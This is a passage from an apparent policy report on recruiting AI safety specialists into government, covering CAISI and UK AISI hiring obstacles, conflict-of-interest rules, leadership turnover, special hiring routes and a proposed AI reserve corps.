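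However, a moderate raise is most likely to attract people whose pay is already close to the government's, and many of them work at universities and nonprofits. If AISI hires a university's best AI safety researcher, the government gains an employee but loses an independent adviser, and Britain has no more expertise than before. The hire can still be worthwhile, because an official is available every day and can see secret material. But a government that raises pay should also fund the training of more specialists, or it will mostly be taking them from other work in the public interest.

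## Obstacles to hiring other than pay

A specialist who accepts the lower salary still has to get through the hiring process. One imaginary applicant is a researcher at Anthropic who tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. She is an American citizen, owns shares in the company and is applying for a technical post at CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. The waiting times in the table come from the surge-capacity report by O'Brien and colleagues, which the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) also published.

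| Step | What officials check | Typical time | Why she may drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and assessment | Citizenship, qualifications, skills | Three to six months, even by faster routes | Another employer makes an offer, or a screener misreads her résumé |
| Security vetting | Finances, foreign contacts, drug use | Several months for Secret; six months to over a year for the highest clearances | The wait, or questions she would rather not answer |
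| Ethics review | Her shares, her spouse's, and her ties to Anthropic | No standard time; longer for complicated holdings | She would have to sell or give up shares |
| Start date | Building access, equipment, training | A few weeks | The post has changed or disappeared |

Some of these steps can overlap, so the total wait can be shorter than the sum of their times. But if hiring takes four months and the agency starts a nine-month clearance only after choosing a candidate, she waits 13 months. Suppose 5% of the remaining candidates accept another job each month. After four months 81% would still be available, and after 13 months only 51%.

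### Application and assessment

Human resources staff are usually the first to review an application, comparing the résumé with the written requirements for the post. Agencies have traditionally also asked applicants to rate their own skills in a questionnaire. Federal agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the federal personnel office.

Jennifer Pahlka, a deputy chief technology officer under President Obama, has described the case of Jack Cable, who won a contest to find security holes in Air Force websites when he was 17 and then applied to work for the Pentagon's digital team. His résumé listed the programming languages he knew, but a reviewer who did not understand it rated him unqualified. He got the job only after senior people intervened.

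Hiring managers are more likely to overlook qualified candidates in AI. LawAI points out that the field is new to federal hiring teams, which are often short of staff, and that some highly skilled researchers have no advanced degree, so managers can't rely on degrees to identify them. A manager without technical knowledge can also hire someone who knows the vocabulary but has never run a serious test. That may do more harm than leaving the post empty, because a bad evaluation can lead officials to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

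Practical tests help with both problems. Candidates for technical posts at Britain's AISI take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding exercise, according to UK AISI's *Careers*. The Chance to Compete Act, which the US Congress passed in 2024, pushes agencies to test candidates' skills instead of relying on self-ratings. But a specialist has to design and mark the tests. If 200 people apply and each test takes half an hour to mark, marking takes 100 hours of the specialist's time, which is a lot for a small team.

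The job application may deter some researchers. The Trump administration's 2025 hiring plan added short essay questions, one of which asked applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. The personnel office later said that applicants could leave the essays blank. A scientist whose job would be to report unwelcome test results might still doubt that the government wants to hire her.

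### Citizenship

If the researcher were Indian or Canadian, her application would probably end here. Federal agencies generally hire only citizens for permanent posts, with narrow exceptions. Only citizens can get a security clearance, although an agency can sometimes give a foreigner limited access to secret material. LawAI counts the citizenship rule among the main barriers to hiring AI specialists, many of whom were born abroad.

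Many of those immigrants will eventually become citizens, but it takes a long time. A researcher born in India can wait more than a decade for permanent residence and then usually needs another five years before applying for citizenship. Someone who was at the forefront of the field at 28 could be well into middle age by then.

AI companies can hire foreign experts more easily than American agencies can. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that barred access by any foreign national. Saunders points out in *AIPolitics 21* that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic was therefore employing people whom the government considered too risky to have access to the company's newest models. An American agency could not easily have hired these people to test the models.

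Britain treats nationality and clearance as separate matters. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsors their visas. Staff in non-technical posts, such as policy, must meet the civil service's nationality requirements, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status.

Some AISI posts require vetting, which also delays foreigners. The two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. The Brazilian engineer could start immediately only in a post that involved no secret material.

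The American rule guards against foreign governments that could threaten employees' relatives in their home countries to get what a team learns by testing models for weapons knowledge. AISI faces the same risk but controls it by restricting what each person sees. CAISI could employ more foreigners on unclassified work if the law let it, though they would be less useful in a crisis that involved intelligence.

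### Security vetting

Investigators interview the researcher's family, friends, neighbors and colleagues, and check her finances and foreign contacts. A Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, the intelligence that agencies guard most closely, takes at least six months and often a year or more. The agency pays more than $5,000 for a first Top Secret investigation.

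An outside expert may not need the higher level of security clearance for every task, but an agency preparing for an AI-enabled attack cannot know in advance which intelligence it will have to show her.

Past drug use is a particular problem for people from San Francisco, where AI companies are concentrated and attitudes to drugs are more relaxed than in Washington. Most American states have legalized marijuana for at least some purposes, but federal officials can still count its use against an applicant. Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others overlook it after several years. Agencies sometimes make exceptions for people they badly need, but without consistent standards. Candidates who cannot predict the result may prefer not to answer questions about their drug use at all.

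Working at an AI company can also complicate the check on foreign contacts. Many of her closest colleagues may be foreign nationals, and each relationship may give an investigator more to look into, even though none of this makes her disloyal.

Some agencies grant an interim clearance after a first review of the paperwork, which can save several months. Others restrict what the holder may do so tightly that an interim clearance is of little use. Moving to another agency can add weeks or months more. The second agency is supposed to accept the first one's clearance, but officials interpret the standards differently. In a crisis, this would delay even people who already work for the government.

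### Ethics review

The researcher's shares are a bigger obstacle to hiring her than her foreign friends. A federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars officials from participating personally and substantially in any "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. The law treats the interests of a spouse, minor child or outside employer as the official's own, along with those of any company with which the official is negotiating for a job.

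A test of Anthropic's next model is a particular matter because the result could affect the company's value. A policy aimed at a small group of companies, such as frontier AI developers, can be one too. An ethics lawyer might also tell her to stay out of testing OpenAI's model if a damning report on it seemed certain to help Anthropic. She could work on a tax reform affecting the whole economy, but tax is outside CAISI's work.

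She could keep a small holding, because an exemption lets officials own up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies affected by a specific case. The exemption did not cover Anthropic shares before the November share sale, and few of the company's staff are likely to own so little. According to LawAI, even unvested shares create a potential conflict as soon as an employee receives them.

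#### Selling the shares

If she stayed out of every case that affects Anthropic, she would have little to do, so she would probably have to sell her shares. If the government gives her a "certificate of divestiture", she can postpone the capital gains tax by putting the money into approved investments, such as government bonds or broad funds. But she would still miss any later rise in the share price, and she would usually lose her unvested shares.

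Anthropic could try to compensate her for the loss. In the early 1980s Boeing gave five employees a total of $485,000 when they left for government jobs, mostly in the Defense Department. The Supreme Court ruled in *Crandon v. United States* (1990) that this was legal because Boeing had paid them before they became officials. To guard against favoritism, ethics rules now normally require a recruit who gets a special payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer to stay out of cases involving that employer for two years.

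Even without such a payment, she should avoid cases involving Anthropic for her first year if a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality, unless the agency decides it needs her on them. So CAISI might hire her for her knowledge of Anthropic's models and then need special permission to use that knowledge.

#### Waivers and short appointments

An agency can waive the conflict law if it decides the official's financial interest is too small to affect the integrity of her work. Each waiver depends on the facts of the case, so a job applicant can't count on getting one.

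In 2025, the White House gave conflict-of-interest waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Before he received them, he and his firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments. That November, the New York Times reported that he had kept hundreds of technology investments that could benefit from policies he promoted. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. The waivers allowed an experienced investor to serve in government, but left him open to suspicion whenever he made a decision that helped the industry.

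People who expect to work for the government for no more than 130 days in a year can become "special government employees". If an Anthropic employee did this, the company could keep paying her salary, which the law forbids for nearly all regular officials. But she would still be banned from working on matters that affect her own finances, and she could not get a certificate of divestiture, which lets regular officials defer capital gains tax on assets they sell to avoid conflicts of interest.

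#### Limits on later jobs

Legal restrictions also continue after an expert leaves government. She may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case, such as a contract or an investigation of one company, in which she took a substantial personal part as an official. For two years, the ban also covers cases that were under her responsibility in her last year, even if she did not work on them herself. Senior officials may not lobby their old department on anyone's behalf for a year after leaving.

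None of these rules stops her from joining OpenAI the next day. They limit her contacts with the government, and she could usually still do research or advise colleagues behind the scenes. But employers may set stricter limits than the law does. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) warns its staff that if they take a substantial part in a matter as special government employees, they will not be able to work on it when they return. A professor could therefore have to abandon a research program after a few weeks of public service.

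A CAISI tester who starts negotiating for a job at OpenAI must stay out of matters that affect the company, even before she leaves government. Since only a few companies develop frontier models, a tester who negotiates with two or three of them could have very little left to test.

### Movement between AI companies and government

People move in both directions despite these rules. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, was in charge of AI safety at CAISI in mid-2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, discussed his move to OpenAI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The lifetime ban would not normally cover work on that plan, because the plan is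 a general policy and not a case about particular companies.

A salary paid from outside government can raise the same suspicion as a former job. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* questioned the role of outside-funded experts in the Biden White House. It highlighted Open Philanthropy, a funder whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, held a stake in Anthropic that had reportedly grown to about $500 million. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had taken leave to advise Biden on AI, replied that he had "scrupulously complied" with the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same legal route to hire AI experts.

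These cases show that people move, but not whether it changes their decisions. Researchers have measured that in other fields. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient toward other firms where they might have hoped to work.

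Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues found more reassuring evidence in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015). They followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Those who later joined law firms that defended companies against the commission had generally been tougher on companies than their colleagues, perhaps because toughness demonstrated their skill to future employers. In Washington, however, the researchers found some signs of favoritism.

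An AI tester is probably more like the SEC lawyers, since finding a serious flaw in a model would impress any future employer. An official who decides whether to delay a model's release is more like the patent examiners, because a company could later reward a favorable decision with a job. That suggests applying the rules most strictly to people who make decisions. No comparable study of AI officials exists, and one would be hard to carry out because so few people have done these jobs.

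Conflict-of-interest rules deter many of the people the government most needs, as critics say, but abolishing them would undermine trust in the government's work. If CAISI cleared a model that later helped someone attack a hospital, few people would trust a report by a tester who owned $2 million of the developer's shares, even if the report was honest. Agencies could instead keep the rules but deter fewer candidates by telling them before they apply which shares they would have to sell, and by deciding on waivers within days. LawAI also suggests information barriers that keep temporary staff away from decisions affecting their employers. Such barriers would work better in a big agency than in a team of 20 who all work on the same few models.

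### Whether the job will last

Once the agency has approved the researcher, she normally waits a few weeks for a badge, a computer and access to agency files. She also has to learn who can make which decisions. Then she begins a trial period, usually a year or two, during which the agency can dismiss her much more easily than a long-serving colleague.

The risk of losing a government job used to seem minor. In February 2025 the Trump administration, which wanted a smaller and cheaper government, told agencies to dismiss staff in their trial periods, and about 25,000 people lost their jobs. Courts later ordered the government to take many of them back, but the lawsuits continued for months. In August, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management said he expected the federal workforce to shrink by about 300,000 people, or one in eight, over the year.

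The cuts reached agencies that prepare for disasters. About 1,000 people left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and elections from hackers. An employee told Cybersecurity Dive that around 2,200 remained. The administration had proposed cutting the agency from about 3,732 funded positions to 2,649, according to Federal News Network (2025). Because some of the funded positions were already empty, most of the staff losses expected under the proposal happened before Congress voted on it.

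The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the university research that trains future specialists, lost roughly a third of its staff between the start of 2025 and April 2026. That month President Trump reportedly dismissed the entire board that helps set the agency's policy, according to AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026). Board members serve six-year terms, partly so that no single president picks them all.

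Mary Ellen Callahan argues in Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. The dismissals fell on the most recent hires, including specialists whom agencies had spent months recruiting, and the next group of candidates saw this happen. Supporters of the cuts could reply that a smaller workforce leaves more money for a few excellent specialists. That would be a reasonable exchange, but agencies did not use the savings that way.

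### CAISI's changes of leadership

The center the researcher is applying to has had an especially unsettled history. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

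The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had slightly more than 20 staff in late 2025, when it was trying to grow. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published that December, invited software engineers, cybersecurity specialists and biologists to join "a startup within government", with offices in San Francisco and Washington. The administration's AI Action Plan had given the center 17 tasks, about one per staff member.

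CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and reported that Britain's AISI had almost six times as much. The Associated Press reported that AISI's budget was about eight times CAISI's regular $10 million. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million on AISI, although it has no AI company as large as OpenAI or Anthropic.

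In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the center's director. Burns was the sort of expert the center had been trying to attract. He gave up Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. He started on a Monday, and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post account quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

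The Post's sources said officials were worried about Burns's time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply chain risk. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

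An administration can reasonably hesitate to put a company's recent employee in charge of testing that company's models, but this one knew where Burns had worked when it hired him. He had also given up his financial interest in the company, as conflict-of-interest law intends. The timing was bad for him, since Anthropic filed for its share sale in June and by September was aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Other Anthropic employees considering government jobs now know that selling their shares may not be enough to win the White House's trust.

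Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. The department gave CyberScoop no further details about why he left. One official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, demanded to know why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. There is strong public evidence that Burns was forced out, but little that Fall was.

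Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director. Officials said in July that they expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in November.

In June 2026 the administration also stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer. The center did release a joint assessment with AISI in July of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But Khanna complained that it no longer published what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own plan had asked for such research. Many scientists value publication, and they would find a post there less attractive than one at AISI.

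### Closer to the White House

By October the center had been renamed again, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. That month the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions about AI.

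In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or tone down findings the AI industry disliked, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could run such institutions. Others replied that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

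The events of 2026 lend some support to that reply. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, Fall received a briefing on their capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested one of them days beforehand. Yet Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. The center had been more independent, but decision-makers could ignore it.

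But those advisers already disagreed about how far to restrict AI companies. A tester who reports informally to one of them may feel pressure to produce results that suit that adviser, and without published reports, outsiders couldn't tell whether that had happened. The center could have both influence and independence if its staff briefed the White House directly but published their findings on a fixed schedule, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If the administration lets the center resume regular publication, critics will have much less to worry about.

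A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's role into law and raise its annual funding to $20 million. Transformer argues that the extra stability might help the center attract talent. A president could still dismiss a director after four days, but the law would make it harder for an administration to change the center's purpose or close it. That protection may matter more than the extra funding to a candidate deciding whether to give up her Anthropic shares.

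## Special routes for bringing specialists into government

Most governments have legal ways to hire faster than their ordinary rules allow. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one to appoint senior specialists for two years at a time. American agencies have several, and one could conceivably let a company researcher start work within two weeks, though with tight limits on what she could do.

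### How AISI hires without open competition

British departments must normally choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this recruitment, can make an exception under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 if the needs of the civil service justify it or the appointment is part of a government employment program.

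AISI wanted to hire people whom AI companies were also trying to recruit, and who expected to start work about a week after applying, so it went to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. The two bodies devised a "class approval", which the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes.

Ordinarily, a department needs the Commission's permission for each senior appointment it makes by exception. A class approval covers a type of post before the department knows who will fill it. To get one, AISI had to show that its goal was urgent and that it could not find the skills elsewhere in government. It also had to accept conditions on which posts it could fill this way and how it would assess candidates, including several technical and behavioral interviews. If a candidate meets the conditions, AISI can make the appointment without asking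 again, but must report it to the Commission. The Commission first allowed a small number of posts, raised the number once it was satisfied with AISI's reporting, and has since extended the approach to other organizations.

Open competition exists partly to stop ministers from giving jobs to their friends, so exceptions attract suspicion. In August 2024 Ian Corfield, a banker who had donated to Labour politicians, gave up a paid Treasury post he had obtained by exception and became an unpaid adviser. AISI's posts carry less of this risk because an interviewer can test whether someone writes good software much more easily than whether they will give a minister good general advice.

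Every six months, the Civil Service Commission publishes a list of senior appointments made under the exception. *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people at AISI, all on 24-month temporary appointments. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer, and several software engineers, who probably qualify as senior because of their pay. The other 18 people on the list, in other programs, were all on secondment from other employers, so AISI was the only body listed that used the approvals to hire people directly.

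The list omits junior posts and names withheld for confidentiality, so it does not show how many of AISI's staff arrived this way. The one-week figure is what candidates expect, and hiring at AISI may well take longer.

### AISI's size and turnover

AISI opened in November 2023. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to the AI Security Institute's job advert *Director AISI*. An advert from that spring, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, gave a total of around 250. The difference may come from how contractors or seconded staff were counted, so it is poor evidence that 50 people left.

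Even the lower figure is nearly ten times CAISI's staff in late 2025. Class approvals explain only part of the difference, since AISI also has much more money, can pay technical allowances, and has its own recruiting team. That team seeks out people at AI companies and startups who would not normally consider government. But when AISI advertised for someone to lead the team, it would consider only applicants who already had an active security clearance, which excludes most outsiders. The post was temporary parental cover, so there was probably no time to vet anyone.

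Most public evidence about retention concerns changes in leadership. Adam Beaumont was AISI's director in April 2026, AISI advertised the post in June, and Henry de Zoete was director by October, when he appeared as a witness in UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, appeared at the same session as co-founder of Resolution. In the June advert, AISI said it expected the next director to stay for at least three years, but this was not a contractual duty.

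Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had helped build AISI and worked with the Commission on the class approvals. By making her vice-chair, the government kept some of her experience without requiring her to work full time.

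AISI still had Prime Minister Andy Burnham's attention after these changes. On November 29 its two directors warned him in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. That would require many more people with the skills AISI already struggles to find.

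### The American routes

American agencies can hire specialists under several authorities, each with its own rules on whom they can hire and what those people can do. The table relies mainly on LawAI, and on an undated CAISI job notice for direct hire. The last row covers special government employee status, although this is a label agencies give to people they have hired by another route.

| Route | Who is eligible | Who pays | Time to hire | Work allowed |
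|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act loan | Staff of universities, FFRDCs and other nonprofits | Agency, employer or both | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Nearly anything except supervising federal staff; up to two years, extendable to four |
| Expert or consultant appointment | People from any employer | Agency, unless the expert waives pay | Potentially short, but often months | Advice and project leadership; nothing the agency's regular staff already do |
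| Schedule A, "critical hiring need" | People from any employer | Agency | Conceivably days to two weeks | Whatever the need is; 30 days, extendable to 60 |
| Other Schedule A appointments | Depends on the version: professors, technical experts or fellows | Agency | Usually weeks to months | Varies; professors can serve 130 days a year, fellows up to four years |
| Direct hire | Anyone who meets the advertised requirements | Agency | Shorter than a normal competition, but still requires an advert | Ordinary agency work; up to four years in the CAISI notice |
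| Special government employee status | Anyone expected to serve 130 days a year or fewer | Agency, outside employer or both | Depends on the hiring route | Depends on the hiring route |

The loans are named after the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The expert stays on the staff of a university or nonprofit, which negotiates with the agency over who pays the salary. A charity can also cover the cost by giving money to the employer, so the government could borrow an expensive specialist for free.

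An agency could borrow someone from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but not from Anthropic, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has a legal commitment to a public purpose but still makes profits for its shareholders. Lawyers on both sides must approve each loan agreement, and the agency must certify that a new lender is a nonprofit. The certification is permanent and other agencies can rely on it, so a second loan from the same organization should be quicker.

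Agencies can appoint experts and consultants who work for companies or have no employer. Their government pay cannot exceed the top General Schedule rate, which was about $163,000 a year in 2025 before locality pay. Experts who waive this pay may keep receiving their normal salaries from their employers. If they work only when called, their appointments can continue indefinitely.

The rule against doing regular employees' work makes this route less useful for quickly enlarging a small expert team that a government has already built. An agency that has never tested an AI model could hire an outside expert to do it, but CAISI, which tests models every week, might not be allowed to hire the same person to help its overworked testers. LawAI warns that internal reviewers may narrow such a post or reject it.

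Schedule A is a set of hiring exceptions for posts where the usual examination of candidates would be impractical. Most of these exceptions are open to company staff, and none bans regular work, as the expert route does. The government normally has to pay the people it hires this way, because Schedule A doesn't generally allow unpaid service. Its main advantage is that the federal personnel office can create a new exception without asking Congress, and LawAI recommends creating one for AI emergencies.

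Direct hire lets an agency with a severe shortage hire without ranking candidates or giving preference to military veterans. In CAISI's notice, everyone who meets the minimum requirements goes forward to the hiring manager. But human resources staff screen the applications first, reading only the first two pages of each résumé, and an AI researcher must show "customer service" experience as well as technical skill.

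The successful candidate must then pass a drug test and disclose her finances. CAISI may also require a one-year trial period, after which she loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping her advances the public interest. Direct hire makes it faster to choose between candidates but doesn't shorten the delays before and after that choice. Researchers who remember the dismissals of 2025 may also dislike the trial period.

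Before someone starts work as a special government employee, the agency must estimate in good faith that the work will stay within the 130-day limit. If a crisis lasts longer than expected, the person keeps the status for the rest of that year, and the agency must then reconsider it.

### Getting a company researcher in two weeks

Suppose hackers use an AI model to attack hospital computers, and an agency wants the Anthropic researcher from the hiring example within two weeks. Anthropic couldn't lend her to the agency because it is a for-profit company. Direct hire would take too long because the agency would have to advertise the job, screen applicants and choose one. An expert appointment might work if reviewers quickly agreed that her work would differ from that of the agency's own staff.

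The best way to bring in a specialist from Anthropic is Schedule A's hiring authority for critical needs. The agency would write a short job description, appoint her for 30 days and make her a special government employee so that Anthropic could keep paying her. LawAI thinks the rules could conceivably allow this to be done in days or a couple of weeks, but few agencies have staff who could complete every step so quickly.

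The specialist would arrive without a security clearance. She could study attack code that the hospitals had shared, reproduce the attack on an isolated computer and explain to officials how it worked, but she could not see intelligence about who was responsible. Even a Secret clearance usually takes longer than the 60 days she is allowed to serve in any 12 months under this authority.

Her shares would cause more trouble if the hackers had used Anthropic's own model. Conflict-of-interest law would keep her out of decisions affecting the company unless she got a waiver, even though this is the model she knows best. The agency might then do better to leave her in her job, ask Anthropic to make her available for questions, and have its own staff check the answers.

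If the hackers had used another developer's model, she would be freer to help, but she would know the model less well, and its developer might not want a competitor's employee to see its secrets. The two-week route therefore works best for an unclassified problem that needs general skill with AI models. For anything else, the agency has to choose and vet people before the crisis.

### Results of recruitment drives

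President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 began a "talent surge" across the federal government. The White House promised to hire 100 AI professionals by the summer of 2024, and in July it announced that agencies had hired more than 200. The personnel office had helped by allowing agencies across the government to use direct hire for several kinds of AI job.

The surge easily beat its target, but the total included "AI-enabling" staff, who support technical work but may not be able to test a model themselves. Many of the recruits were still in their trial periods when the Trump administration began dismissing probationary staff in February 2025. A month later the government closed 18F, its in-house technology consultancy.

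In February 2024, the Department of Homeland Security announced a more focused program, an AI Corps of 50 specialists who would help with tasks such as stopping fentanyl smuggling and protecting critical infrastructure. It introduced the first ten in June and eventually hired about 50, so it also met its target, though some of them soon left.

The Trump administration announced a much bigger program, the US Tech Force, in December 2025. It planned about 1,000 two-year posts, mostly for people early in their careers, paying roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Within days, Scott Kupor, who heads the personnel office, said about 25,000 people had expressed interest. The first recruits were due to start by the end of March 2026. Private companies agreed to offer training and to consider hiring participants afterward, which could make a short government job more attractive to people who want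 a career in industry.

| Drive | Announced target | Reported response or result |
|---|---|---|
| AI talent surge | 100 professionals by summer 2024 | More than 200 hired by July 2024 |
| DHS AI Corps | 50 specialists in 2024 | About 50 hired, some soon gone |
| US Tech Force | About 1,000 two-year posts | About 25,000 expressions of interest in December 2025 |

These headline figures count people entering the hiring process or the government, not specialists at work today. Hiring can fall far short of plans, as in South Korea's AI unit, which expected to fill only seven of its 26 posts. A better measure would be how many recruits remain after a year and what they do. The Tech Force will mostly modernize ordinary government systems, so even a thousand good software engineers there would leave CAISI short of people who can evaluate a dangerous model.

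### A reserve of vetted experts

Several proposals would let specialists stay in their normal jobs and work for the government only when it needed them. In 2021 and 2023, members of Congress introduced bills for a National Digital Reserve Corps, whose members would work for the government about 30 days a year. LawAI proposes an AI reserve corps designed more specifically for emergencies.

A program office would choose reservists by skill from companies, universities, federally funded research and development centers, nonprofits and independent researchers. LawAI divides the relevant expertise into eight categories, including model testing, hardware and data forensics, so the office could see which skills it lacked. The office would arrange clearances in advance and run regular exercises with the agencies that would use the reservists. In a crisis, an agency could call up the reservists it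 needed as special government employees, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

Exercises are important because they let reservists meet the officials they would work with before an emergency. A chip engineer who first meets the hospital regulator during a blockade may spend days learning who can authorize anything. The program office would also learn which reservists respond when called and which can explain their work to a minister. It could then replace people who had lost interest or whose skills were out of date.

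American law already requires employers to take back military reservists after their service, with limited exceptions, and in 2022 Congress extended this protection to FEMA's civilian reservists. The same rights would keep AI reservists from losing their jobs because they served. They might still worry about missing a promotion or an important experiment, which no law can easily prevent.

Military reserves can also recruit directly from technology companies. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil of OpenAI. They advise part time while keeping their jobs. The arrangement shows that very well-paid people will join a reserve, but it quickly raises conflicts of interest, because their companies may sell to the military they advise.

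The government would have to decide where to put the program. LawAI considers the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST, the parent agency of CAISI. The White House has prestige but little capacity to run operations, and a new president can easily drop a program there. The Energy Department employs many scientists and regularly works with universities, but emergency response is not its main job. Homeland Security already responds to emergencies and has experience calling up extra staff. NIST has the most relevant technical center, but CAISI's changes of leadership in 2026 make it a risky place for a program that depends on specialists' trust over many years.

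### Whether employers would let them go

The main objection to a reserve is that a serious AI crisis would hit employers at the same time as the government. If a widely used model started behaving dangerously, its developer would need every safety researcher it had, and rival developers would be checking their own models for the same fault. LawAI notes that some academics struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times with plenty of notice. The loan rules also let the lending organization end an assignment at any time.

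Universities continued to pay the scientists who advised SAGE during the pandemic, which is somewhat encouraging. But an AI company, unlike those universities, might need its experts to repair a product during a crisis. The reserve can therefore expect universities to be more willing than companies to keep paying staff who advise the government, and should take this into account when recruiting.

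Suppose that in an AI emergency companies release only 20% of their reservists, while universities and nonprofits release 80%. A reserve of 300 people drawn entirely from companies would provide 60. If half came from companies and half from elsewhere, it would provide

150 × 0.2 + 150 × 0.8 = 150

The mixed reserve provides two and a half times as many people, though fewer of them have recently worked on the newest models. Sixty company researchers might be more useful than 150 professors when a model misbehaves, but the larger group would probably help more in an attack that requires specialists to visit dozens of hospitals.

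The government could also require employers to release reservists. Britain can call up its military reservists, but employers may ask for an exemption or a delay if losing someone would seriously harm the business. Under a similar rule, an AI company would make that request during the emergencies the reserve is meant for, and an official would have to decide whether the researcher was more useful at the company or in government. Sometimes she should stay at the company, because she can fix a dangerous model there and moving her to a government office would delay the repair.

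Compulsion would also discourage people from joining, because a researcher whose employer disliked the idea might never sign up. It would be better for the employer to agree in advance to release a minimum number of people, and to name substitutes if it needs to keep the original ones. The government could pay for the lost time. LawAI points out that companies may also want to help so they can maintain good relations with officials or repair their reputations after their own model has caused harm. Those motives make their employees more likely to come, but they also give the agency a reason to have independent experts check what those employees say.

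A reserve could avoid some of these negotiations by contracting with firms instead of individuals. The EU's cybersecurity reserve, created by a law that took effect in 2025, pays approved private companies to be on call for major attacks. If no attack comes, governments can use the prepaid services to test their defenses. An AI reserve could do the same, so that specialists would do useful work in quiet years and get to know the systems they might one day have to repair.

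### How long specialists should stay

A new recruit from an AI company may know what went wrong last month in training the latest models, but after four years in government, their knowledge of training could be badly out of date. Short postings regularly bring in people with current knowledge, and they suit people who would never accept a permanent government career. But each time someone leaves, the government loses what they have learned about how ministers make decisions and which tests failed before.

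The share of time lost to turnover depends heavily on the length of the posting. Suppose each post stays empty for four months between occupants, and each newcomer needs three months to become fully useful. The table shows how much of the time a fully useful person would hold the post.

| Length of posting | Posting plus vacancy | Fully useful months | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 10 months | 3 | 30% |
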